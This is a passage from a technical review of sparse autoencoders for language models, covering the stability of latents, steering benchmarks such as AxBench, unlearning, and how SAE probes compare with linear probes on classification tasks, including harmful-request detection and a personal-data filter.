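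The evidence so far suggests that most runs find the same core directions, along with many others that vary from run to run. Finding a direction in most runs does not show that it cannot be split into simpler features. If a combined "blue square" latent lowers the loss, every seed may find it.

### Which uses need stable directions

Directions must recur across training runs if researchers use them to claim that a model has a certain concept, to count its concepts or to infer from a missing latent that a concept is absent. They must also recur if researchers compare two models using separately trained SAEs, because some of the differences will come from the random seeds. Researchers can carry labels over to a new SAE only if its latents match the old ones.

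A detector or steering direction taken from one saved dictionary does not need to recur in other training runs, because its user can test it on the task and other teams can load the same file. Song and colleagues count steering among the uses that assume consistency, but consistency matters for steering mainly when someone replaces the SAE and has to choose and test the latent again. Recurrence also doesn't matter much when a latent only suggests a hypothesis that a researcher then checks in the data. A run with a second seed can even help here by suggesting patterns that the first run missed.

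Checking stability need not be expensive. Lim and colleagues predicted it from six statistics of a single training run, and their classifier ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. The most useful statistic was how close a latent's column lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more often, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70m ranked 77% of pairs correctly on GPT-2 after they rescaled the statistics. For a claim that depends on one latent, retraining is a more direct check. Two more seeds would cost $48 at the Gemma example's $24 per run, and searching the new dictionaries for one direction takes almost no computation.

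## Changing a model's behaviour through a direction

An SAE supplies thousands of labelled directions for steering a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on hundreds of concepts, and SAE latents did worse than the difference of class means and far worse than a written prompt. The earlier demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet had made steering look like one of the best uses of an SAE. Since *AxBench*, researchers have raised the SAE scores, mostly by using labelled data or extra tests to choose the latents.

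### Adding, removing and fixing

Let x be the activation, d the decoder column of one latent, z the latent's value on the current token, and α a strength that the researcher chooses. The usual operations are:

- Adding the direction: x′ = x + αd
- Removing the latent's contribution: x′ = x − zd
- Fixing the latent at α, which researchers also call clamping: x′ = x + (α − z)d

You can add any direction to the model's activations without running the SAE. Removing a feature or fixing its value requires the encoder to compute the feature's activation, z. Removing a feature is the same as fixing its value at zero.

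In code, researchers often set a latent to a value α by encoding the activation, changing one entry and decoding the result. The decoder then returns x̂ + (α − z)d, which lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Computing the error e = x − x̂ beforehand and adding it back gives x + (α − z)d again. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in *Steering LLMs?*, following Templeton and colleagues. The steering formula in Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, has no error term, so later layers receive the intended change added to x̂ instead of x.

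The plane with three directions shows why the error matters. Suppose A is present at strength 2 and B at strength 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87), only the latent for A fires, at 1.5, and the error is (0, 0.87). Removing A's latent leaves (0, 0.87) if the error is added back. Otherwise it leaves (0, 0), which erases B as well. Removing B's latent changes nothing, because it never fired. So if removing a latent doesn't change the output, the model may still represent and use the concept.

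The effect of fixing a latent's activation also depends on the token. Fixing it at α = 3 strengthens the latent on tokens where it is inactive but weakens it on tokens where it already fires at 5. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) used addition to avoid such reversals.

If adding a direction makes a model write about weddings, the direction is sufficient to produce that effect, but the model may use something else when it writes about weddings unaided. Steering can push activations far outside their usual range, and almost any large push will change what the later layers do. When Wu and colleagues tested fixing latents, they used values up to 100 times a latent's highest recorded value. Removing a latent on ordinary text is better evidence that the model uses it, provided that the removal changes the behaviour in question and leaves unrelated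 behaviour intact. The earlier example of the two "green" directions provided this kind of evidence, since suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer about grass.

Failed steering is hard to interpret too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports steering Gemma-3-12B separately with the three latents that ranked highest on a set of reasoning examples. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it fell with two latents and stayed the same with the third. A latent involved in reasoning could still disrupt it when turned up too far. A rise in accuracy would not have settled whether the latents are involved in reasoning either, because simple changes of wording can also raise scores on these tests.

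### AxBench

Wu and colleagues studied two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the public labels of Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples.

To test steering, the team gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated responses at 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept (c), whether it addressed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

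score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. Five of the instructions served to choose the best strength for the concept, and the other five supplied the final score.

For detection, each method had to distinguish new passages containing the concept from passages without it. Some of the passages without it used a related word in another sense. The detection score is the probability that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

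| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which learns a small edit to activations | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
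| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The SAE's average of 0.165 means that at least five in six SAE-steered responses failed completely on one of the ratings, because the lowest possible score above zero is 1. The difference of means did only a little better, beating the SAE in 58.7% of comparisons, counting ties as half, while prompting beat it in 94.5%. Setting latents to fixed values instead of adding their directions lowered the SAE's average to 0.088.

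Methods that detected concepts well were often bad at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A probe only has to separate two sets of examples, so its vector can include components that cancel out noise but don't help produce the concept.

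The choice of concepts should have favoured the SAEs, since every concept came from the label of an existing latent. But those labels came mostly from the text that activated each latent, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the result. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to steer the chat version with SAEs trained on the base model.

For the supervised methods, generating 144 examples for a concept cost about $0.008. Examples for 73,728 concepts would therefore cost about $590, similar to the cost of labelling the dictionary in the earlier example. The SAE contributed the list of concepts, so someone who already has a list would save little by using an SAE, and in this test would have got worse steering.

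### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues blamed the choice of latents. They use one score to identify latents that detect something in the input and another to identify latents that shape the output. To compute either score, they first multiply the latent's decoder column by the matrix that turns final activations into predictions, then list the 20 tokens the direction promotes most.

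The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers run the model on a neutral phrase, "In my experience," with the latent turned up strongly. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one the model now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) × p

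Few latents in Gemma-2-2B had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were mostly high in the first half of the network, and output scores in the last third. A latent at layer 8 that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Turning it up had no visible effect until the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up led the model to write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

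The team then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
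| LoRA, AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But at layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench's figure was already present without filtering. Filtering raised the team's own unfiltered score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

The scoring procedure may explain some of the rest. The team used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and drew its own sample of instructions. It also averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench describes taking the harmonic mean for each response. Suppose one response contains the concept but ignores the instruction (2, 0, 2), and another does the reverse (0, 2, 2). Scored separately, both get 0. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and a score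 of 1.2. The scores for prompting and the other baselines come directly from AxBench, so these changes could not have raised them.

The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, while the baselines were tested on all 500. In the team's wider sample, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of latents. If the filter removes the latent for a concept a user needs, the user must use another method.

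Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found no gain from filtering latents by output score. In *From Input to Output*, they built an agent that describes both what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, then used those descriptions to pick latents for steering. They applied every filter to the same set of steered responses, so only the choice of latents differed. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, their filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, so the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered score was 0.140, which puts their filter at about 0.17. In AxBench, the difference of means scored 0.178 at the same layer, and prompting scored 0.731.

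The agent's descriptions confirm that a label based on activating text is a poor guide to steering. Among 215 latents for which it found good descriptions of both the activating text and the promoted text, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. One latent responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst", which have no apparent connection to it.

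### Choosing latents with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen started with topics that users had tagged on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose firing predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B. On several forums, the steering scores came close to AxBench's scores for LoRA, about 0.6, but stayed below those for prompting. Also filtering the latents by output score raised the steering scores only a little.

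This method selects concepts as well as latents, because it keeps a tag only if some latent matches it well. Prompting also scored higher on these simple topics than on the original labels, so part of the SAE's gain comes from an easier test. The LoRA scores are for AxBench's own concepts, not these topics. Jørgensen and Hansen also could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its public SAEs.

SAEs have done better when researchers combined many latents into one steering vector. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four ways of choosing the latents, all using contrasting examples of wanted and unwanted output. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Knowledge conflicts" are cases where a text contradicts what the model learned in training.

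| | Unsteered | Difference of means | Linear probe | Four SAE methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, less toxic text | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 |
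| Llama-2-7B, less toxic text | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 |

Every SAE method at least matched the difference of means, except on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE can improve on a direction computed from the same labelled examples. A likely reason for the improvement is that picking latents discards parts of the difference that are unrelated to the target. However, the comparison has no prompting baseline, and a model may well write more cheerfully if prompted to.

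The usual ranking of latents was not optimal either. When the researchers replaced half of the top 100 latents with random picks from lower in the ranking, some mixtures steered better. They then added latents whose decoder columns resembled those of the top-ranked ones, hypothesizing that feature splitting had spread one concept across several latents. This raised success by up to 4.5 percentage points.

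### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

Steering towards a topic is a loose test, because many different interventions will make a model mention baseball. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in 2024, is stricter. For example, a model can give both the country and the language of Paris. A tester sets the latents thought to carry the country to the values they have when the model processes "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The causal editing scores in the earlier comparison with frozen controls come from RAVEL.

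When Chanin repeated the test on one SAE, the overall score barely changed, but the "cause" score, which measures success at changing the target fact, had a standard deviation of 0.019. The score for preserving other facts must have moved by nearly the same amount in the opposite direction, so the average hides a trade-off. Two SAEs with the same overall score could differ in whether their edits fail to change the target fact or also change other facts, and detecting this from a single run would require a gap of 0.075 in the cause score.

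The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares several ways of finding where a model represents a given variable. Directions trained with supervision did best, though they had the advantage of being trained on swaps much like those in the test. SAE latents did no better than individual neurons, whose mixed meanings SAEs were supposed to untangle. The neurons didn't have the supervised method's advantage, and using them doesn't require a dictionary.

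### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Supervised methods are no help if nobody can collect the examples they need. Marks, Rager and colleagues constructed such a case in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could rely on gender. The usual remedies are to add female professors and male nurses, or to label gender separately and remove it, but the experiment allowed neither.

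SHIFT finds the latents that most affect the classifier's answers. A person reads the passages that activate each latent and decides whether that latent concerns the profession or something irrelevant. The researchers then remove the irrelevant latents' contributions. This made the classifier depend much less on gender, although nobody had labelled the biographies by gender.

A later forum post reported that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks, discussing Smith and colleagues' negative results online, accepted that the task was easier than it had seemed and said he was now less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. But he still thought the case without labels was important, because almost no other technique can attempt it. His example of a harder problem is distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes,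 since the two usually give the same answer in ordinary training data.

Word deletion doesn't need gender labels either, so on this task it meets the same restriction as SHIFT and doesn't need an SAE. It works because English expresses gender in a few obvious words. No such list of words exists for "what the user believes", so word deletion would fail there. SHIFT might fail too, if the dictionary has no latent for the concept or if absorption has split it across many latents. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the restriction would arise in practice, since a team willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could collect better data instead. The case for SHIFT depends on finding a real task where collecting that data is impossible and the latents still work.

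### Forgetting biology and avoiding regular expressions

Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried in 2024 to make small Gemma models forget hazardous biology by suppressing related latents. Setting the latents to zero had little effect, so the researchers had to set them to negative values, which the SAE itself never produces. Suppressing a single latent could make a model fail some of the biology questions with few side effects. Suppressing enough latents to cover several topics damaged other abilities as much as or more than RMU, an existing method that finetunes the model to forget. RMU also takes less compute, so the SAE's results on this task do not justify the compute used to train it.

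Karvonen, Pai and colleagues had more success the same year in stopping a model from using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, in its code. Wu and colleagues cite this as an example of SAEs giving the best available trade-off between suppressing a behaviour and preserving ability. Regular expressions are a narrow target with a distinctive form, whereas knowledge of biology is spread over many facts that overlap with harmless ones.

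### Side effects and the search for a strength

In AxBench, every steering method made responses less relevant to the instruction as the strength increased. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and consider prompting more useful in production. When they amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then added a warning about drinking. The judge scored this response 1.5 out of 2.

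The combined SAE vectors reduced fluency slightly. On sentiment in Llama-2-7B, the most successful SAE method succeeded far more often than the difference of means, but it lowered a fluency score from 4.43 to 4.26, while the difference of means lowered it to 4.37. Such scores can miss damage to other abilities. Duan cites a 2024 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which SAE steering made a model better at refusing harmful requests but worse at unrelated tasks. A team that plans to leave steering on all the time would therefore need to retest the model's general abilities.

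Duan tried to predict side effects before steering. If u_j is the value of latent j in a later layer, a small push along d changes it by roughly

Δu_j ≈ α ∇u_j · d

where ∇u_j is the direction in which u_j rises fastest. A push that overlaps with many such directions disturbs many latents. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistent the effect was across contexts and how many later latents it disturbed. Simple statistics, such as how close a latent's column lies to its neighbours, predicted both better than firing frequency or activation strength did. Latents chosen this way were cleaner on both measures in GPT-2, but on only one in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, and the benefit in Gemma-2-2B was partial. The best predictor also changed from model to model, so a new model needs its own set of test interventions before anyone can screen its latents.

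The standard metrics for an SAE can't replace testing. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and found that neither L0 nor reconstruction error reliably predicted which SAE best balanced safety and usefulness.

Every method that adds a direction requires a search for the right strength. AxBench generates 140 responses per concept and rates each one three times. The 420 ratings cost about 6 cents at GPT-4o-mini's prices, assuming 500 tokens in and 100 out per rating. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 responses for each latent, at 20 strengths. With an SAE, the user must also choose a latent. Computing the output score takes about 6 seconds per latent on one GPU, which is 50 minutes for 500 latents and about 123 hours for a dictionary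 of 73,728. The agent that describes both ends of a latent uses about 760,000 tokens per latent. Prompting takes one request to write the prompt, and if the result is poor, the user can edit a sentence and try again.

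## Prediction on held-out labelled data

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information about a label that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly. A classifier trained on the latents (an SAE probe) can therefore beat one trained on the raw activation only if the latents make the information easier to learn. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents might need fewer labelled examples, or it might avoid fitting accidental patterns that don't hold in new data. Researchers have looked for both advantages since 2024 and have rarely found either when comparing SAE probes with a good baseline.

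### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one statement follows from another, or whether a text contains the phrase "living room". They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at layer 20 on the last token of each text. They trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, using up to 1,024 examples: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network.

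The SAE probes used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Each probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the positive and negative examples. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

With this many methods, an SAE probe would sometimes score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured what a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to the toolkit, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". The researcher picks whichever method scores best on validation data, and only then looks at the test data. Suppose a linear probe scores 0.91 in validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.89. The researcher would pick the SAE probe, so adding it to the toolkit would lower the test score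 by 0.01.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, or flipping up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels also spoil the validation data, so in the label-flipping test they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any setting, and the results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

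With very few examples, the procedure often picked SAE probes, mostly because many methods had perfect validation scores and ties went to SAEs. Choosing latents also requires labels. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents that each fire on a random tenth of texts, regardless of their label. With two positive and two negative examples, each latent has a 0.1² × 0.9², or 0.8%, chance of firing on both positives and neither negative. About eight of the 1,000 would separate the four examples perfectly by chance.

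Two features of the set-up may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage, and a third slightly favoured them. Because the toolkit included several SAE probes, the team had several chances to pick one that had overfitted, though SAE probes also lost when the team compared the best of each kind directly. The team chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and an SAE probe may do better at a layer where the concept has its own latent. The team also used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents, which slightly favoured the SAEs.

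Newer SAE designs have not changed the result much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that beats earlier SAEs on SAEBench's smaller set of probing tasks, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. The result on the larger set is more trustworthy, because Chanin found that its score was the most reliable of the standard ones.

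### New kinds of text

Kantamneni and colleagues altered the test data for eight tasks. They changed the language in three, changed names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in three more, and used existing harder versions of a grammar task and an entailment task. SAE probes often generalised worse to this data than logistic regression did.

The "living room" task shows how a readable latent can cause this. One latent, labelled as mentions of living rooms or parlours, had an AUC of at least 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Its label describes the meaning of the phrase but omits the latent's dependence on language.

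They also tried to repair the probes by having OpenAI's o1 model read the descriptions of the top eight latents for a task and rank the latents by relevance, then dropping the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for entailment, but did not help with identifying politicians. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. For "living room", the latent that o1 ranked last, whose description was about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French text, at 0.65.

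A suitable latent may exist even when researchers cannot identify it from the training data. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that distinguish questions the model can answer from questions it cannot. On passages like those in training, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. On other kinds of question, the accuracy of both varied widely. At layer 20, some latents worked well for yes/no questions, equations or questions about celebrities, but they were not the latents selected using the training data. Combining several latents didn't beat the best single one on new kinds of question. To find the right latents, a researcher would need labelled examples of the new kind of question, and could use the same examples to train a new linear probe.

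### Finding faults in a dataset

SAE probes did better at revealing problems in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical text and compared it with the labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where the two differed were clearly mislabelled, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then voted on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent was much more accurate than a linear probe. But the two were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

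In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that fired mainly on full stops distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In a set of news articles, one latent identified three of the subject categories with an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by responding to text length. A classifier that relied on either pattern would score well on these datasets but not on reformatted versions of the same texts.

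Smith and colleagues also found a flaw in their dataset of harmful and harmless requests. One of the best latents responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. They doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read the data. An SAE for any model can reveal a flaw in the text, so researchers can use this method even when no SAE exists for the model they want to probe.

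Linear probes can expose the same faults with a little more work. Kantamneni and colleagues listed the sentences labelled grammatical that a linear probe scored as most likely to be ungrammatical, and again found mostly label errors. For the AI-text dataset, they ran a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation. Running Gemma-2-9B on that much text takes about 5 × 10^16 operations, roughly 70 times fewer than collecting activations and training the SAE in the single-layer example. The SAE still has two advantages. Labels for public SAEs are already online, and separate latents can expose several patterns at once, whereas a probe combines them into one score. An accidental pattern that is only the third most useful to a probe might not show up among the tokens it responds to most strongly.

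### Reading every token

Most of the tests so far used the activation on one token. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic instead used each SAE latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They reported that probes on these values detected dangerous biology questions slightly better than baseline probes on each activation entry's highest value in the prompt. Using these maxima handicaps the baseline, because a single entry of an activation usually has no particular meaning.

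Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison on 60 datasets with a better baseline. It learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ_s exp(x_s · q)

Here x_t is the activation on token t. The vector v detects the concept, as in a linear probe, and q determines how much weight each token gets.

| SAE probe | Baselines | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
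| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and weighted tokens | 8.7% |

Much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage came from using the whole text rather than only the last token. In a comparison with last-token baselines, SAE probes would appear to win on one dataset in five.

### Harmful requests and lost information

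Smith and colleagues tested generalisation on detecting harmful requests, a task that matters to a company running a chatbot. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources. The test set included harmless prompts that looked harmful, as well as attempts to get round the model's safeguards that did not appear in training. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones.

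No single latent could fit even the training set well. About 20 latents were enough for familiar kinds of prompts but not for new kinds. Finetuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ to test whether the choice of latents was the problem. This probe can use every latent at once, so its score doesn't depend on which latents are selected. The table shows how much lower it scored than a linear probe on the original activations.

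| | Training prompts | Held-out, same kind | New kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE finetuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With e for the reconstruction error, a linear probe on the original activation computes

w · x = w · x̂ + w · e

The reconstruction probe has no access to e, the part of the activation that the SAE discards as error. This hardly mattered on familiar prompts, where x̂ contained enough to separate the two classes. On new kinds of prompt, the ordinary probe evidently relied partly on information in e. A drop of 0.048 in AUC from near perfection means misranking about one pair in 20 instead of fewer than one in 1,000. There may still be a direction in x̂ that works on all the prompts, which the training set was too narrow to reveal. Either way, a better method for choosing latents would not have fixed the problem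 on its own.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help. Their SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Accidental patterns may also have latents that are just as good, so that training a probe on few latents would not favour the real signal. They suspect a mixture of these. They had already used SAE latents to clean the dataset, which removed accidental patterns that the linear probe might otherwise have learned. The comparison therefore somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

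### What sparse probing tests

Marks objected that these experiments are weak evidence about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe using a few of those concepts might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect this. He thought it would be fairer for a person to use the labels to approve or reject latents.

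The pruning experiment with o1 was a small version of that test, using a language model instead of a person. Pruning helped only a little, but the experiment covered just three tasks and used short automatic labels, so a careful human review might do better. In SHIFT, the method for removing gender from a profession classifier, a person rejects the latents, and this worked on an easy task.

The DeepMind team replied that if an SAE is to be justified by its practical use, it should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. They would have been happy with a result slightly below the linear probe's. The large gap suggested to them that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. They also said that many other results contributed to their pessimism, which led them to work less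 on SAEs.

Another participant in the discussion argued that the model may have a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it. A good SAE would find the model's concept and score worse wherever it differed from the human labels. If the concept and the labels had a correlation of 0.98 and each applied to half of the prompts, they would disagree on only 1% of them. Few of those prompts would appear in a training set, but a test set designed to be tricky could consist largely of them. The participant suggested that predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

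This objection defends SAEs as descriptions of the model more than as detectors. Smith and colleagues anticipated part of it, accepting that people define harmful intent loosely, but they thought this made it surprising that linear probes generalised so well. They also considered it a bad sign if a well-functioning SAE does not isolate the concepts that users need. Someone who has to block harmful requests needs the human definition, and the linear probe matched it almost perfectly. Marks's argument weakens the inference from a poor SAE probe to a poor dictionary, but it does not change that practical conclusion.

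### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-known result in favour of SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the outcome. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal data in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a probe on its activations labels every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the probes on messages written by a language model, then tested them on real ones.

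SAE probes lost less accuracy than activation probes when applied to real messages instead of artificial ones. They also beat attention probes, which learn how much weight to give other tokens, even though Goodfire had tried many settings for the attention probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Other figures in the report don't show a benefit from the SAE. The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when prompted to find personal data, but that gap shows the value of reading activations instead of asking the model. The probe also cost 10 times less to run than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1, which had comparable accuracy. However, Goodfire notes that an activation probe on the same small model would save as much. These costs exclude training the SAE.

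The strongest baseline was DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model than Llama, which Goodfire finetuned on the same artificial messages without using Llama's activations. It matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them when finding half of the tokens counted as success. Goodfire answers that a team already running Llama can add new probes with almost no extra compute and without affecting the old ones, whereas finetuning a model for a new category might worsen its performance on the others. This is a good reason to use probes, but it applies to linear probes too. The reasons to prefer SAE probes are that they perform better on real messages and that people can inspect the latents they use.

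### Why the results differ

Goodfire was surprised that SAE probes won and suggests several reasons. The shift from artificial to real messages may be larger than in earlier studies. Its SAE had only 8 times as many latents as the activation has entries, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, so Goodfire's may have split concepts less. The probes classified tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. The language probably matters, since the SAE probes won on artificial data in Japanese and in the mixed set but not in English.

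The type of classifier may matter as well. Goodfire's main activation probe used XGBoost and its SAE probe used a random forest, another method built from decision trees. Each branch of a tree usually tests a single input. This suits latents better than entries of an activation, because latents often have a meaning of their own and entries mostly do not. Goodfire also tried logistic regression and kept whatever worked best. The attention probes, which can use whole directions, came closer to the SAE probes than the XGBoost probe did. The same issue affects Goodfire's finding that SAE probes are more robust to wrong labels, because nearly all of those tests used random forests. Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regressions and found no such benefit on average.

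Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that linear probes did much better than the best SAE even on artificial activations with perfect labels, so errors in the labels cannot explain why linear probes usually win.

The choice of baseline explains more. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported a positive result, but they combined latents from all the tokens and compared them with activations from the last token only. The 60-dataset test showed that a baseline that reads all the tokens removes much of such an advantage. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues discuss Gallifant's result in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies. They note that both Gallifant's study and the 60-dataset test examined ways of combining tokens, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Isolating the cause, they add, would require the same model, data, latents and classifier.

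Several newer studies have compared the two kinds of probe. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used eight text-classification datasets. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compares probes for parts of a protein's shape, such as helices and strands, in the protein model Boltz-1.

| Task | Measure | Raw activations | SAE latents |
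|---|---|---|---|
| Eight text datasets, Pythia-70M | Accuracy | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Eight text datasets, Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy | 95.62% | 94.63% |
| Protein helices, Boltz-1 | F1 | 0.85 | 0.73 (best single latent) |
| Protein strands, Boltz-1 | F1 | 0.82 | 0.51 (best single latent) |

In Boltz-1, a probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the F1 score of the raw-activation probe in the main part of the network and about 82% in the part that generates the structure. Most of the loss therefore comes from relying on a single latent, which also makes such a probe easy to interpret.

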